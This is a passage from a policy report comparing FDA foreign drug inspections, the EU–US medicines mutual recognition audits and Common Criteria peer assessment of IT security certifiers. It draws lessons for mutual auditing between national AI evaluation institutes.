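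The practical problems in India were small. During the first phase, investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business. At another, which was already under an import alert, the staff weren't ready for an inspection. The investigators went to different factories the next day. On two other visits, a regulator from another country was already there.

The trial may not fully isolate the effect of surprise. For safety, the FDA decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit, although most of its earlier foreign inspections had one. Unless the announced visits also had two, the extra investigator could account for part of any increase in findings.

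The FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. That May, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories. *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025) reported that the aim was to treat foreign and American companies more equally. Equal treatment is a reasonable ground for the policy even if unannounced inspections find no more problems than announced ones.

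The change has gone furthest in India. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) gave figures for inspections by its offices in the two countries:

| FDA office | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 unannounced (about 65) | 87% of 76 unannounced (about 66) |
| China | 19% of 192 unannounced (about 36) | 61% of 114 unannounced (about 70) |

The percentage in India nearly doubled, but the number of unannounced visits was about the same as in all of the previous year. In China, the number nearly doubled too. An FDA official later confirmed that unannounced drug inspections in the two countries rose in fiscal 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. None of these figures measures whether the visits found more problems.

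### Serious findings and selection effects

The FDA now inspects fewer drug factories than it did before the pandemic. GAO gives these counts by fiscal year:

| Location | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Sites, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 |
| Other foreign countries | 505 | 25 | 319 | 1,684 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,671 | 365 | 1,065 | 4,743 |

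In 2023 the FDA made about 36 inspections for every 100 sites in India, 22 in the United States and 18 in China. It inspected Chinese factories about half as often as Indian ones.

Foreign and American factories had almost the same rate of serious findings. From fiscal 2018 to 2020, the FDA classified 244 of 2,286 foreign inspections (10.7%) as needing official action, compared with 203 of 1,812 domestic ones (11.2%). India and China had higher rates than the United States.

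When the FDA announced the 2025 expansion, it claimed to find deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, according to *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Daily Intake. GAO reported deficiencies in 66% of foreign inspections and 64% of domestic ones. Both claims may be correct, because GAO counted only drug factories, while the FDA's announcement referred to about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, which include food and other products as well as drugs.

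Neither comparison measures how good the factories are, because the FDA uses a risk score to choose the ones where it expects trouble. Inspections prompted by a complaint or an earlier failure are also more likely to find problems, and their share changes from year to year. In fiscal 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most routine visits, 30% of all inspections led to the most serious classification, compared with 13% in 2019. The number of such classifications did not rise, but the percentage did because the FDA had mostly stopped visiting the factories that were likely to pass.

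Advance notice probably works in the opposite direction. If foreign factories used their weeks of warning to hide or fix problems, equal rates of serious findings would mean that their ordinary practice was worse than American factories'. The data aren't enough to confirm this. To test it, the FDA would need to visit comparable factories with and without notice, using the same number of investigators, and compare the findings before anyone downgraded them.

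Unannounced visits since 2025 raise a similar problem. If the FDA reserves them for companies it already distrusts, a high rate of serious findings will mostly reflect which companies it chose to visit.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, won FDA approval for many generic drugs using false test data. An employee brought the fraud to light. In 2004 a senior executive asked Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information at the company, to check the data behind its products. Thakur's findings went into a presentation to directors. According to a 2013 *Fortune* article by Katherine Eban, the presentation described fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. Thakur resigned and in 2005 began passing information to the FDA.

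FDA investigators inspected Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India in early 2006. They found incomplete testing records and an inadequate programme for checking how long drugs stayed stable in storage. The FDA sent a warning letter that June. In September 2008 it issued an import alert that blocked more than 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second Indian factory. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal penalties and civil settlements.

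To find out how long a drug keeps, a laboratory stores samples and tests them at set intervals, often months apart. In one of Ranbaxy's deceptions, according to the US Justice Department's account of the guilty plea, staff ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of one another, but the company reported dates that fit the schedule. To detect this, an investigator would have had to compare the reported dates with the laboratory's original records, as in an OECD study audit, because it was not visible on the production line or in the report. The investigator would also have needed some reason to choose those tests out of thousands.

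Thakur supplied that reason, but the FDA took about three years from the first tip to issue the import alert. Ranbaxy kept selling drugs from its Paonta Sahib factory to the American market for most of that time. Thakur received about $48 million of the settlement under an American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Few employees of AI evaluators could expect a similar reward, and one who told a foreign government about a flawed weapons-risk test might be prosecuted for revealing secrets.

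### Staff, interpreters and the backlog

GAO has criticised the FDA's foreign inspections since 1998, and it traces many of the current problems to a shortage of investigators. Vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Vacancy rates were highest in the offices abroad, whose staff can most easily make surprise visits, with four of seven posts empty in India and seven of nine in China. Officials told GAO that some staff feared arbitrary enforcement of Chinese security laws.

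Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main American pool and lost the same number. Most of those who left took other jobs at the agency, often with less travel. Officials gave the example of an investigator who left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit for an inspection in China that began on Monday. Another investigator told GAO about being assaulted on a foreign trip. New recruits typically need two or three years of experience before they can inspect a foreign factory alone, and in June 2024 more than a third of the pool lacked that experience.

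Another weakness is that the FDA has generally relied on interpreters supplied by the factory under inspection, and it cannot be sure that they translate everything accurately. An interpreter paid by the company could soften an employee's answer without the investigator noticing. The FDA designed a trial of State Department interpreters in China, covering between 34 and 119 inspections, but in May 2024 it did not expect to begin before the end of that fiscal year. It had given priority to the trial of unannounced visits.

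The pandemic then left a backlog of inspections. From March to October 2020, the FDA did three foreign drug inspections, down from more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. By fiscal 2022, over 80% of its planned surveillance inspections were at factories it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, up from 30% in 2020. This left little time for other factories with the highest risk scores. The share of higher-risk factories in the plan began to recover in fiscal 2024.

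FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports that the FDA conducted 989 surveillance and for-cause inspections in total in fiscal 2024, still below the more than 1,300 in 2019, while its catalogue of factories has grown. RAPS reported that Sweeney admitted the agency had not managed to inspect factories every two years.

### Market access and AI evaluators

A government could write a similar rule for AI. If country B doubted a weapons-risk test from country A, it could ask to audit the evaluator. If the evaluator refused, B could treat the model as untested, and the developer could not sell it there. This might work well with a private evaluator, because the developer is its customer and could require co-operation in the contract.

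It would work less well with a national institute, which has no sales in B to lose. A developer can't order a government office to open its files, so B would be punishing the company for a decision by A's government.

B also needs a market valuable enough to make inspection worth accepting. Foreign factories admit the FDA because American sales are valuable. If a small country made the same demand, a developer might withdraw its model, and that country's businesses would lose a tool they depended on. B would then be tempted to make an exception, as the FDA is when a drug is scarce. Enforcement would also be harder, because customs officers can hold a container of tablets at a port, but people can use a model over the internet or, if its weights are public, download a copy.

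The FDA's experience is of limited help in planning the visit itself, because its investigators inspect companies and do not audit the Indian or Chinese regulator. The host government mostly has to grant visas and leave the investigators alone, but visa rules and security laws still slowed the FDA's work in China. If country B sent inspectors to country A's national AI evaluation institute, the government that issued their visas would also run the office they were inspecting.

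## Joint audits under the EU–US medicines agreement

Under a mutual recognition agreement, the FDA relies on European inspections of factories in the European Union, and EU countries rely on FDA inspections of factories in the United States. Each side audited the other's inspectors before agreeing to rely on their work. The FDA did part of its checking by watching European countries audit one another.

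The inspections check compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how companies make and test drugs and what records they keep. EU law sets these rules for every member state, but national authorities, called inspectorates, enforce them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates their work.

### From the 1998 agreement to full recognition

The United States and the EU first agreed to recognise each other's drug inspections in 1998, but they never put that part of the agreement fully into effect. *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a 2017 trade article, attributes this partly to the FDA's doubts that inspections were equally good across Europe. The FDA considered some countries' systems equivalent to its own and others not comparable, but the EU would accept an agreement only if it covered all its members. Another recurring problem was how much detail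 from inspection reports the two sides could share.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA two new powers. The first, described in FDA's *Mutual Recognition promises new framework for pharmaceutical inspections*, was to recognise a foreign authority's inspections if the FDA found that authority capable of meeting American requirements. The second, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), was to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments without the company's consent. The FDA must first certify that the government can protect the secrets and get a written promise that it will. AI institutes would probably need a similar legal power to share their test logs, since these contain developers' confidential information.

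The FDA began work with the EU in May 2014. It first observed an audit of Sweden's inspectorate by auditors from the United Kingdom and Norway, and it had observed 13 more audits by March 2017. That month the two sides completed a new agreement, published in *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). They settled the old dispute by agreeing that the FDA would assess each country separately, but that the agreement would end on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed all 28 countries, provided that they had sent their documents on time. Recognition would begin on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had finished at least eight assessments.

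The FDA finished assessing the inspectorates of eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It had never recognised another country's inspectorate, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). The FDA recognised the last of the 28 EU members' inspectorates, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline.

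The FDA recognised some countries' authorities only in part. Its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, which lists the recognised authorities, excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs from Malta's recognition. Slovakia's recognition covers only factories that make nothing but chemically synthesised ingredients for drugs taken by mouth. Malta was among the eight countries needed in 2017 and Slovakia was the last one needed in 2019, so partial recognition may have helped the FDA meet both deadlines without accepting inspections it did not trust.

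### How two countries audit a third

The heads of Europe's national medicines agencies decided in October 2000, before the new agreement, to create the EU's Joint Audit Programme to check that their inspectorates worked to the same standard. It covers 44 inspectorates in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where some countries have separate inspectorates for human and veterinary medicines. EMA's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2020) sets a five-year cycle, which requires eight or nine audits a year.

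These are system audits, and they follow a fixed sequence:

1. A committee of European inspectors, the Compliance Group, draws up the schedule. It gives priority to inspectorates with many earlier problems, recent reorganisations or a long gap since the last audit.
2. EMA announces the audit and asks member states to supply auditors, who are normally experienced inspectors. Two countries usually audit a third.
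3. The inspectorate assesses itself against a checklist, and the auditors review its documents.
4. The auditors visit the inspectorate and normally watch its staff inspect a factory.
5. The lead auditor writes a report with a conclusion on every item in the checklist. It includes the inspectorate's comments and a timetable for corrections.
6. The Compliance Group adopts the report and follows the corrections until they are complete. It can refer serious problems to a wider group of inspectors and finally to the heads of the agencies.

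The checklist's 78 indicators cover the inspectorate's legal powers, staffing, training, inspection planning, laboratory support, and warnings to other countries about dangerous medicines. An auditor can therefore find that a country has adopted every EU rule but employs too few inspectors to enforce them.

For the factory visit, the auditors choose from inspections that the inspectorate has already scheduled, and the inspectorate must agree to the choice. EMA's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2019) gives the detailed procedure. No more than two auditors attend. Before the inspection, the inspectorate briefs them on its plan for the visit and the company's history. Its inspectors then lead the inspection as usual, while the auditors judge whether the inspectors have the right skills, follow their own procedures, cover the critical activities and base their findings on facts.

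The auditors may not question the company unless the lead inspector agrees, and then only to evaluate the inspection. If they think the inspectors have missed something important, they discuss it in private. Restricting questions is sensible because an auditor who asked the right one would improve the inspection they were supposed to judge. Afterwards the inspectorate writes its normal report on the factory, and the auditors write a separate report on the inspectors.

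As in OECD's evaluations, the inspectorate knows in advance which visit the auditors will watch. It may also limit that visit to part of a routine inspection. If it has not yet assigned anyone to the factory, it can send its best inspectors. But the auditors come twice as often as OECD's teams, and they can choose the visit from the full schedule.

The checklist comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a non-binding arrangement among 56 authorities, including the FDA. PIC/S reassesses its members with a similar audit. According to EMA's *Joint Audit Programme*, both programmes adapted an evaluation guide from Health Canada. Since August 2016 the two programmes have accepted each other's results, so a European inspectorate doesn't need two audits of the same work. PIC/S members do not have to accept each other's factory inspections, so the EU and the United States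 still needed their own agreement.

### The FDA as observer and assessor

Observers at European audits have few rights under EMA's 2020 rules. They may not interfere, question the inspectorate during the audit, or ask for copies of the documents the auditors are examining. They may question the auditors at agreed times, and can see the final report only if the inspectorate consents. A country with an EU recognition agreement can also ask to send a co-auditor, who participates fully, but a European always leads the audit.

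An observer with no other source of information would have to trust the European auditors' judgement. The FDA avoided this by making its own assessment afterwards, and it would not start one until the inspectorate had sent:

- the full audit report, with its corrections and the documents behind its most important findings;
- four factory inspection reports, including the one from the observed visit;
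- training records for the inspectors who wrote them;
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest;
- its procedures for training inspectors and completing reports;
- a list of the factories that it supervised.

As an observer, the FDA couldn't demand these papers, but an inspectorate that withheld them could not gain recognition. The FDA then judged whether the inspectorate had the necessary legal authority, managed conflicts of interest, could evaluate risks, supervised factories properly, had and used enough resources, employed qualified inspectors, and could act against unsafe drugs. The inspectorate's procedures did not have to match the FDA's.

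The FDA said it assessed each country separately because EU law sets common requirements but leaves national authorities some discretion in how they apply them. A favorable audit of Sweden's inspectorate was therefore little evidence about Slovakia's. Similarly, the national AI institutes have signed up to the same guidance, but an audit of one would not show whether another had enough biologists or kept its logs.

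### The EU's audit of the FDA

The EU had only one American authority to assess, the FDA. In September 2015, EU officials visited FDA offices, including the headquarters at White Oak in Maryland, and an FDA laboratory. They applied the criteria that European auditors use for EU countries. The EU also compared American manufacturing law with its own. In June 2017, it confirmed that the FDA's inspections of human medicines were equivalent to European ones.

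An American federal agency thus let foreign officials audit its work on its own premises. It had good reason, since it was asking 28 European authorities to open their files. An AI institute might accept an audit on similar terms if it could audit its partners in return, though classified work would be harder to share with auditors than companies' trade secrets.

### Rights that each side kept

Recognition did not end either side's right to check. The agreement includes these powers:

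| Power | Terms |
|---|---|
| Reject a particular report | The importing side gives reasons, such as inconsistencies in the report or defects in the drug, and may ask the inspectors to explain |
| Request a new inspection | The other side's authority answers within 15 days. If it declines, the requesting side may inspect the factory itself |
| Inspect a factory on its own initiative | The visiting side gives written notice, and the host authority may join |
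| Audit the other side's authority | This applies if the authority has gone six years without an audit |
| Suspend recognition of an authority | The suspending side gives reasons in writing and discusses them if asked |

The right to audit is unusual because it allows one side to examine the other's government office as well as its factories. It takes effect only when the normal programme fails. European inspectorates must be audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe. The EU can therefore prevent the FDA from conducting its own audits by holding these on time.

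A joint committee discusses disputes over suspension. The FDA and the EU have one vote each and must decide unanimously, but either side can suspend its recognition of an inspection authority without the committee's approval. It then no longer has to accept new reports from that authority, though it normally continues to accept older ones. Suspending one country's authority leaves the agreement in place for the others, which makes the threat of suspension more credible than it would be if the FDA had to give up every European inspection to punish one bad authority.

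As under the OECD's system, a side that accepts a report relies on its facts but may draw its own conclusions. After a bad inspection, an EU authority may issue a statement that bars the factory's products from the European market, while the FDA might only send a warning letter.

The FDA has continued to inspect European factories. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 199 routine and 28 for-cause inspections in the EU in fiscal 2025, including inspections of medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for the same year, which covers only human drug factories, counts 103 inspections in Europe, including any by partner authorities, and 61 partner inspections worldwide. So the FDA must have done at least 42 of the European inspections itself, though some of those may have been outside the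 EU.

*More FDA Inspections again* describes an industry survey of 26 drug companies and two trade associations, in which about three quarters of the FDA's 2023 inspections in the EU were of a kind that the agreement covers. The agreement describes such inspections as exceptions, but the FDA seems to have used its reserved right fairly often.

### Veterinary medicines, vaccines and factories elsewhere

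The 2017 agreement initially covered most human medicines and left other medicines for later. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (updated June 2026) describes its present scope. Veterinary medicines were added in May 2023, when the EU recognised the FDA for these products and the FDA recognised 16 member states. The FDA confirmed nine more member states by September 2025 and completed the last assessments on 29 May 2026.

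Since that date, companies importing veterinary medicines from the United States have not had to repeat quality tests on each batch in Europe if the manufacturer has already done them. Importers of human medicines have had the same exemption since July 2019. In both cases, the EU granted the exemption only after the FDA had assessed every member state, which gave companies in countries already recognised a reason to want the others to pass.

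Human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma remain outside the agreement's working scope. The joint committee was due to consider them by July 2022, but as of June 2026 it had not decided to include them. For these products, each side must notify the other before a routine inspection and let the local authority join. The committee can use the experience from these joint visits when it decides whether to include the products.

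Since 1 October 2025, following a pilot programme, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States. They decide case by case, and may postpone an inspection they would normally carry out when assessing a new medicine. For example, if the FDA has recently inspected a factory in India, EU authorities might not need to inspect it too. The FDA already used partners' inspections in other countries in fiscal 2021, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for that year.

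The joint audits provide less support for this kind of reliance because European auditors watch an inspectorate in its own country, where the inspectors know the language and can return. They do not see how it performs on a short trip abroad with an interpreter supplied by the factory.

### Whether joint audits build trust

EMA claims that joint visits "establish and maintain mutual confidence among European inspectors", and the agreement's history gives this some support. The FDA and the EU did not get recognition working for 16 years after 1998, but five years after the FDA began observing audits, it had recognised every EU country. However, the 2012 law also came between the two attempts, and without it the FDA could not have acted on any confidence it gained.

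The process was slow, lasting from May 2014 to July 2019 for human medicines and until May 2026 for veterinary ones. For human medicines, the FDA set up two assessment teams and gave each up to 70 days per country after the translated documents arrived. At 70 days per country, the two teams would have needed 980 days to assess 28 countries. The FDA finished about 920 days after the first documents were due.

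The audits also have to continue. HMA, the network of agency heads, reports three audits in 2022, eleven in 2023 and fifteen planned for 2024. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) counts nine on-site audits in 2025. Inspectors cannot visit factories at home while they are auditing another country, and the EU now helps pay for their time.

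In return, both sides hoped to avoid inspecting the same factories twice. RAPS reported that the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019 because of the agreement. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2020) gives figures for fiscal 2019 that can be compared with those for 2025. Both sets include inspections by partner authorities:

| Location | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2025 |
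|---|---|---|
| European Union (2019) or Europe (2025) | 232 | 103 |
| India | 196 | 207 |
| China | 127 | 163 |
| Partner authorities' inspections, all locations | 109 | 61 |

European inspectors did 109 of the 232 inspections in 2019, and the FDA did the other 123. In 2025 the FDA did between 42 and 103 in Europe, depending on where its partners' 61 inspections took place. Its own European inspections therefore fell, even though the 2025 figure covers a larger area. A general shortage of staff can't fully explain the drop, because the numbers for India and China rose. The FDA appears to have moved some of its effort to countries where it expected greater risk, as the agreement intended.

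The decline was interrupted in 2023, when FDA inspections in the EU increased as travel recovered from the pandemic. The number of partner inspections that the FDA used also rose, from 144 in fiscal 2022 to 187 in 2023. The later drop to 61 is hard to interpret, because the FDA reported to Congress that it recognised 368 routine inspections in the EU in fiscal 2025, six times as many. The report with the lower figure covers only human drugs, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. If 61 is the better measure of what the FDA used, it has stopped visiting some European factories without reading many European inspection reports instead.

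EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) found that drug companies had 25% fewer inspections than in 2015–2019, and credited the EU–US agreement with a positive effect. EFPIA, the European federation of research-based drug companies, campaigns for fewer duplicate inspections, so it has an interest in presenting reliance on foreign inspections as a success. But the survey also describes where reliance still fails. Some regulators reject a foreign report because it words the scope of the inspection differently, and some have internal rules that require their own staff to visit every five years.

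The pandemic makes it harder to attribute the change to the audits. When the FDA paused most inspections in 2020, it used European reports partly because its inspectors could not travel, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's findings. But it could substitute these reports for its own inspections only because it had already assessed the authorities that wrote them.

A fall in duplicate inspections is evidence that regulators rely on one another, but it doesn't show that this reliance is justified. Before the agreement, the FDA and a European authority sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year. Comparing their findings would test more directly whether one inspection could replace the other. The FDA warns that two good inspections may differ because each records only what the inspectors saw at the time, so the comparison would need many pairs of inspections.

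Two AI institutes could make that kind of comparison more easily by running the same test on the same version of a model, then comparing their scores and logs. Institutes could also copy the joint audits, with two auditing a third while others observe. For the ten members of the international network, a five-year cycle would require only two audits a year, but test methods and staff can change completely in that time. An annual cycle would require ten audits a year, one more than Europe's 44 medicines inspectorates managed in 2025.

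## Peer visits between national IT security certifiers

As of August 2025, the 36 member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accepted one another's security certificates for IT products such as firewalls, encrypted drives and smart cards. Before the other members accept a country's certificates, foreign officials spend up to two weeks with the body that issues them.

IT security certification is probably the closest established parallel to AI testing. Testers look for weaknesses an attacker could use, so their methods and findings can be sensitive. Several of the certifying bodies also belong to defence or intelligence agencies. The CCRA's member list places the American one in the Department of Defense at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. The British one belonged to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Others are civilian,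 such as Turkey's, which is part of the national standards institution.

### How a product gets a certificate

The Common Criteria are an international standard for describing and testing the security of IT products. A developer writes a "security target", which lists the product's security features and the threats they should counter. A licensed laboratory then tests the product and writes a technical report. A national certification body, or certifier, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The laboratory is the evaluator here, and the certifier is roughly the monitoring authority.

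The CCRA's goal is products that "can be procured or used without the need for further evaluation", according to its *About The Common Criteria*. Some members issue certificates and accept other members' certificates, while the rest only accept them. According to its *News and Events*, 18 members were issuers in March 2023.

### Shadow certification of a new issuer

A country that wants to issue recognised certificates must pass a "shadow certification", in which foreign certifiers follow its work on a real product. This is a system audit, but it also examines individual files closely. CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) divides the process into a document phase, a site visit and a report.

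The applicant agrees to pay all the visitors' costs, whether or not its application succeeds. The visiting team has at least two experts, each with two years' experience as a certifier. Other members may send observers, but the applicant has to confirm that it can accommodate a party of more than four.

About four weeks before the visit, the team starts reading the applicant's procedures, which must be in English. These procedures cover the applicant's legal basis, staff training, record-keeping, conflicts of interest and supervision of laboratories. The applicant must also describe any national laws that affect its evaluations, and declare that none gives its own products an unfair advantage.

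The applicant then offers at least two product evaluations, and the visitors choose one. The evaluations need not be finished, but the laboratory must have analysed most of the evidence. The visitors have less choice than European medicines auditors, so an applicant could offer its two best files. If the chosen file doesn't show enough of the process, the visitors can ask for material from the other.

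For the site visit, the team sets aside two full weeks, though it can leave early. It may read everything the certifier used to oversee the evaluation:

- the laboratory's work plan and technical reports;
- the security target;
- the laboratory's reports of problems it found;
- the certifier's comments on all of these;
- minutes of meetings and the certifier's internal technical records.

The visitors also interview the certifier's staff and sit in on any meeting with the laboratory during the visit. If the laboratory had reported that a firewall stored passwords insecurely, for example, the visitors could follow the problem from that report through the certifier's comments to the final decision, then ask the certifier why it accepted the developer's fix.

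The visitors judge only whether the laboratory's reports gave the certifier enough information to do its job. They do not repeat the laboratory's tests or review its work independently, because the laboratory has its own accreditation. The laboratory can refuse to let them in, in which case the certifier tries to hold the meeting at its own offices. If the laboratory missed a serious weakness but its reports looked thorough, the visitors would probably miss it too. This gap would be larger in AI, because many national institutes have no separate certifier above them.

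The team writes its report before it leaves and tries to agree on the facts with the applicant, recording any disagreement. Its verdict is "compliant", "conditionally compliant" or "non-compliant". An applicant with faults to correct has 30 days to propose solutions and six months to carry them out. The members then vote over 75 days. Acceptance must be unanimous, so a single government can keep out a technically competent applicant.

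Poland became an issuer a little over four years after it joined the CCRA, and Qatar took nearly seven years. Those periods presumably include the time each country needed to set up its certifier, so they don't measure how strict the visitors were.

### Voluntary periodic assessment

After admission, a certifier may undergo a "voluntary periodic assessment" by at least two foreign experts, but only if its government consents. The same rule applies under a smaller European agreement, the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) of the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). Its members aim to assess each certifier at least once every five years. The certifier's government must consent in writing and can withdraw its consent even during the assessment.

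European assessors shadow at least two evaluations. They receive the security target, the laboratory's technical report, the certifier's written comments and the final certification report, and can request other evaluation reports. If the members suspect a certifier is breaking the rules, they should assess it before the others. Such an assessment comes close to a for-cause inspection, though the certifier's government can refuse it.

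If a peer visit has a bad result, the members decide whether the faults found make the certifier's certificates unreliable. They can suspend its recognition or restrict it to less demanding evaluations. The certifier has at most six months to correct the faults, after which the members may withdraw recognition permanently. If negotiations over a disagreement fail, each country can also stop accepting the certificates in question.

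It is hard to tell how often either group has used its powers. CCRA's announcements since late 2012 mention two countries that gave up issuing certificates, but none that lost the right after an assessment. The United Kingdom stopped in 2019, saying that product evaluation was becoming less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole and that few developers wanted British certificates. New Zealand stopped in 2021. The assessors' reports go to the members' committees, so an outsider can't tell whether the assessors found few serious faults or the members dealt with them quietly.

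### Proprietary and classified material

Visitors agree on non-disclosure terms with the certifier before they arrive. If the certifier can't share an internal document, it must supply the information in another form, such as a redacted copy. This is a mild version of the managed access that arms inspectors negotiate. Its weakness is that the certifier does the redacting, and the visitors can't independently check what it removed.

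Some certifiers work inside secure zones that certain foreigners may not enter. CCRA's procedure discourages them from admitting only part of the visiting team. The certifier instead provides a private room outside the zone and makes records and staff available there. This gives all the visitors the same access, but if one of them is barred from the zone, the others may see less too.

Under the SOG-IS agreement, a laboratory or certifier can disclose a company's secrets only if the company has agreed in writing. The FDA, by contrast, can share certain trade secrets with trusted foreign regulators without the company's consent. SOG-IS members mark protected papers "RA in Confidence", give each one a unique number and post them in two envelopes. Unless the originator agrees otherwise, only the recipient's own staff and officials with a need to know may read them. AI institutes could copy these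 rules for ordinary trade secrets, but test questions about pathogens would need stronger protection. The SOG-IS agreement allows stricter handling in individual cases but doesn't describe it.

### The national-security exception

A member does not have to accept a certificate if doing so would conflict with its own law. The most important case is a product being considered for protecting classified information, where the government may refuse to recognise the certificate "in respect of that application only", a phrase in both CCRA's earlier text and the European agreement. A defence ministry might therefore accept a foreign certificate for the firewall on its public website, but run its own tests before using the same firewall on a classified network.

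The exception is narrow enough to leave the commercial market intact. It also means governments don't have to trust one another's certificates where a mistake would hurt them most. A similar clause in an AI agreement could leave states very little to recognise, because a weapons-risk test is itself about national security.

### The ceiling on recognised certificates

The seven evaluation assurance levels of the Common Criteria, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. At EAL2, the laboratory receives limited information about the design and looks for flaws that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At EAL4, it also examines source code and assumes a somewhat more capable attacker. The highest levels call for mathematical methods to verify parts of the design.

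The CCRA once covered certificates up to EAL4. In September 2014, its 26 members adopted a new version that lowered the general ceiling to EAL2, with a three-year transition period. They made an exception for products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of security requirements and tests that governments, companies and laboratories write together for one type of product. These profiles may include checks from levels up to EAL4. If a certificate exceeds the ceiling, other members recognise only the part within it, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

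The members said they wanted comparable, reproducible and affordable results, and products that reached the market without long delays. A deep evaluation depends more on the evaluators' skill and judgement, so another country finds it harder to know whether its own laboratory would have reached the same result. The profiles address this by fixing more of the tests in advance.

### How eight European countries went higher

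The 2010 SOG-IS agreement had eight signatories: France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway. They recognised certificates up to EAL4 for all products, and higher levels for product types on which they had agreed special methods. They began with smart cards and similar devices, for which their shared documents support evaluations up to EAL7.

Smart cards need deeper testing because an attacker can often take one away and work on the chip with laboratory equipment. Several companies at different sites may also contribute to one card. The members therefore wrote a common set of attack methods that every smart card certifier had to know and use.

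To qualify for the higher levels, a certifier must have held EAL4 recognition for more than a year and issued at least three recognised certificates. It then goes through another shadow certification. The other members may also:

- visit its laboratories and question their staff;
- choose products themselves and have the applicant look for weaknesses in them, using the common attack methods.

Giving a certifier a product with known flaws tests its skill directly, which an ordinary shadow certification cannot do. A certifier with perfect records would still fail if it couldn't find the flaws. AI institutes could similarly give a partner a model whose dangerous abilities they had already measured, and check whether the partner finds them.

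The European members accepted deeper evaluations from one another, but they added harder checks and limited this recognition to certifiers that passed them. When the agreement took effect, only the French, German, British and Dutch certifiers had recognition for smart cards, and Spain was a candidate.

### The dispute over the EU's new scheme

The European Union has since replaced these national arrangements with the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC). The European Commission's regulation for the scheme builds on the SOG-IS agreement and its procedures. Countries could issue EUCC certificates from 27 February 2025, according to *EUCC in Application!* (2025), a notice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that, from March 2026, the older national schemes in the EU could no longer issue new certificates.

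The SOG-IS agreement excluded purely commercial certifiers, on the ground that recognition requires trust between government organisations. The EU scheme admits them. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", differ in how capable an attacker the laboratory must consider. According to k-candidate (2025), a personal website with notes on EU product rules, a private certifier needs only accreditation to issue certificates at the substantial level, but for the high level both public and private certifiers also need authorisation and undergo peer assessment every five years.

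The CCRA's members object to recognising certificates issued without government oversight and peer assessment equivalent to their own. In March 2025 their management committee wrote a paper on the coexistence of the CCRA and the new EU scheme, and CSEC, the Swedish government's certifier, has written a procedure for applying it. Eurosmart (2023), a digital security industry association, had already called international recognition a "significant uncertainty" in October 2023 and asked EU countries to keep to the CCRA's rules until the new scheme had an equivalent agreement.

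| | Who certifies | Thoroughness | Peer visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA | A certifier that the members have accepted | EAL2, or up to EAL4 with a shared profile | Required to join, voluntary afterwards |
| SOG-IS | One government certifier per country | EAL4, or up to EAL7 for smart cards | Required to join, then by consent about every five years |
| EU scheme, substantial | Public or private | Basic attackers | Not required |
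| EU scheme, high | Public or private, with authorisation | More capable attackers | Every five years |

The objection is strongest at the substantial level, where certificates are about as thorough as those the CCRA recognises, but a private company can issue them without a visit from any foreign certifier. At the high level, the EU's peer assessments look at least as demanding as the CCRA's voluntary ones, but much of the evaluation is above the highest level the CCRA recognises. For example, France issued EU certificates at EAL4 and EAL5 with additions in May and June 2026, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database. An American certificate from the same period, for the software in a network switch, was at EAL1.

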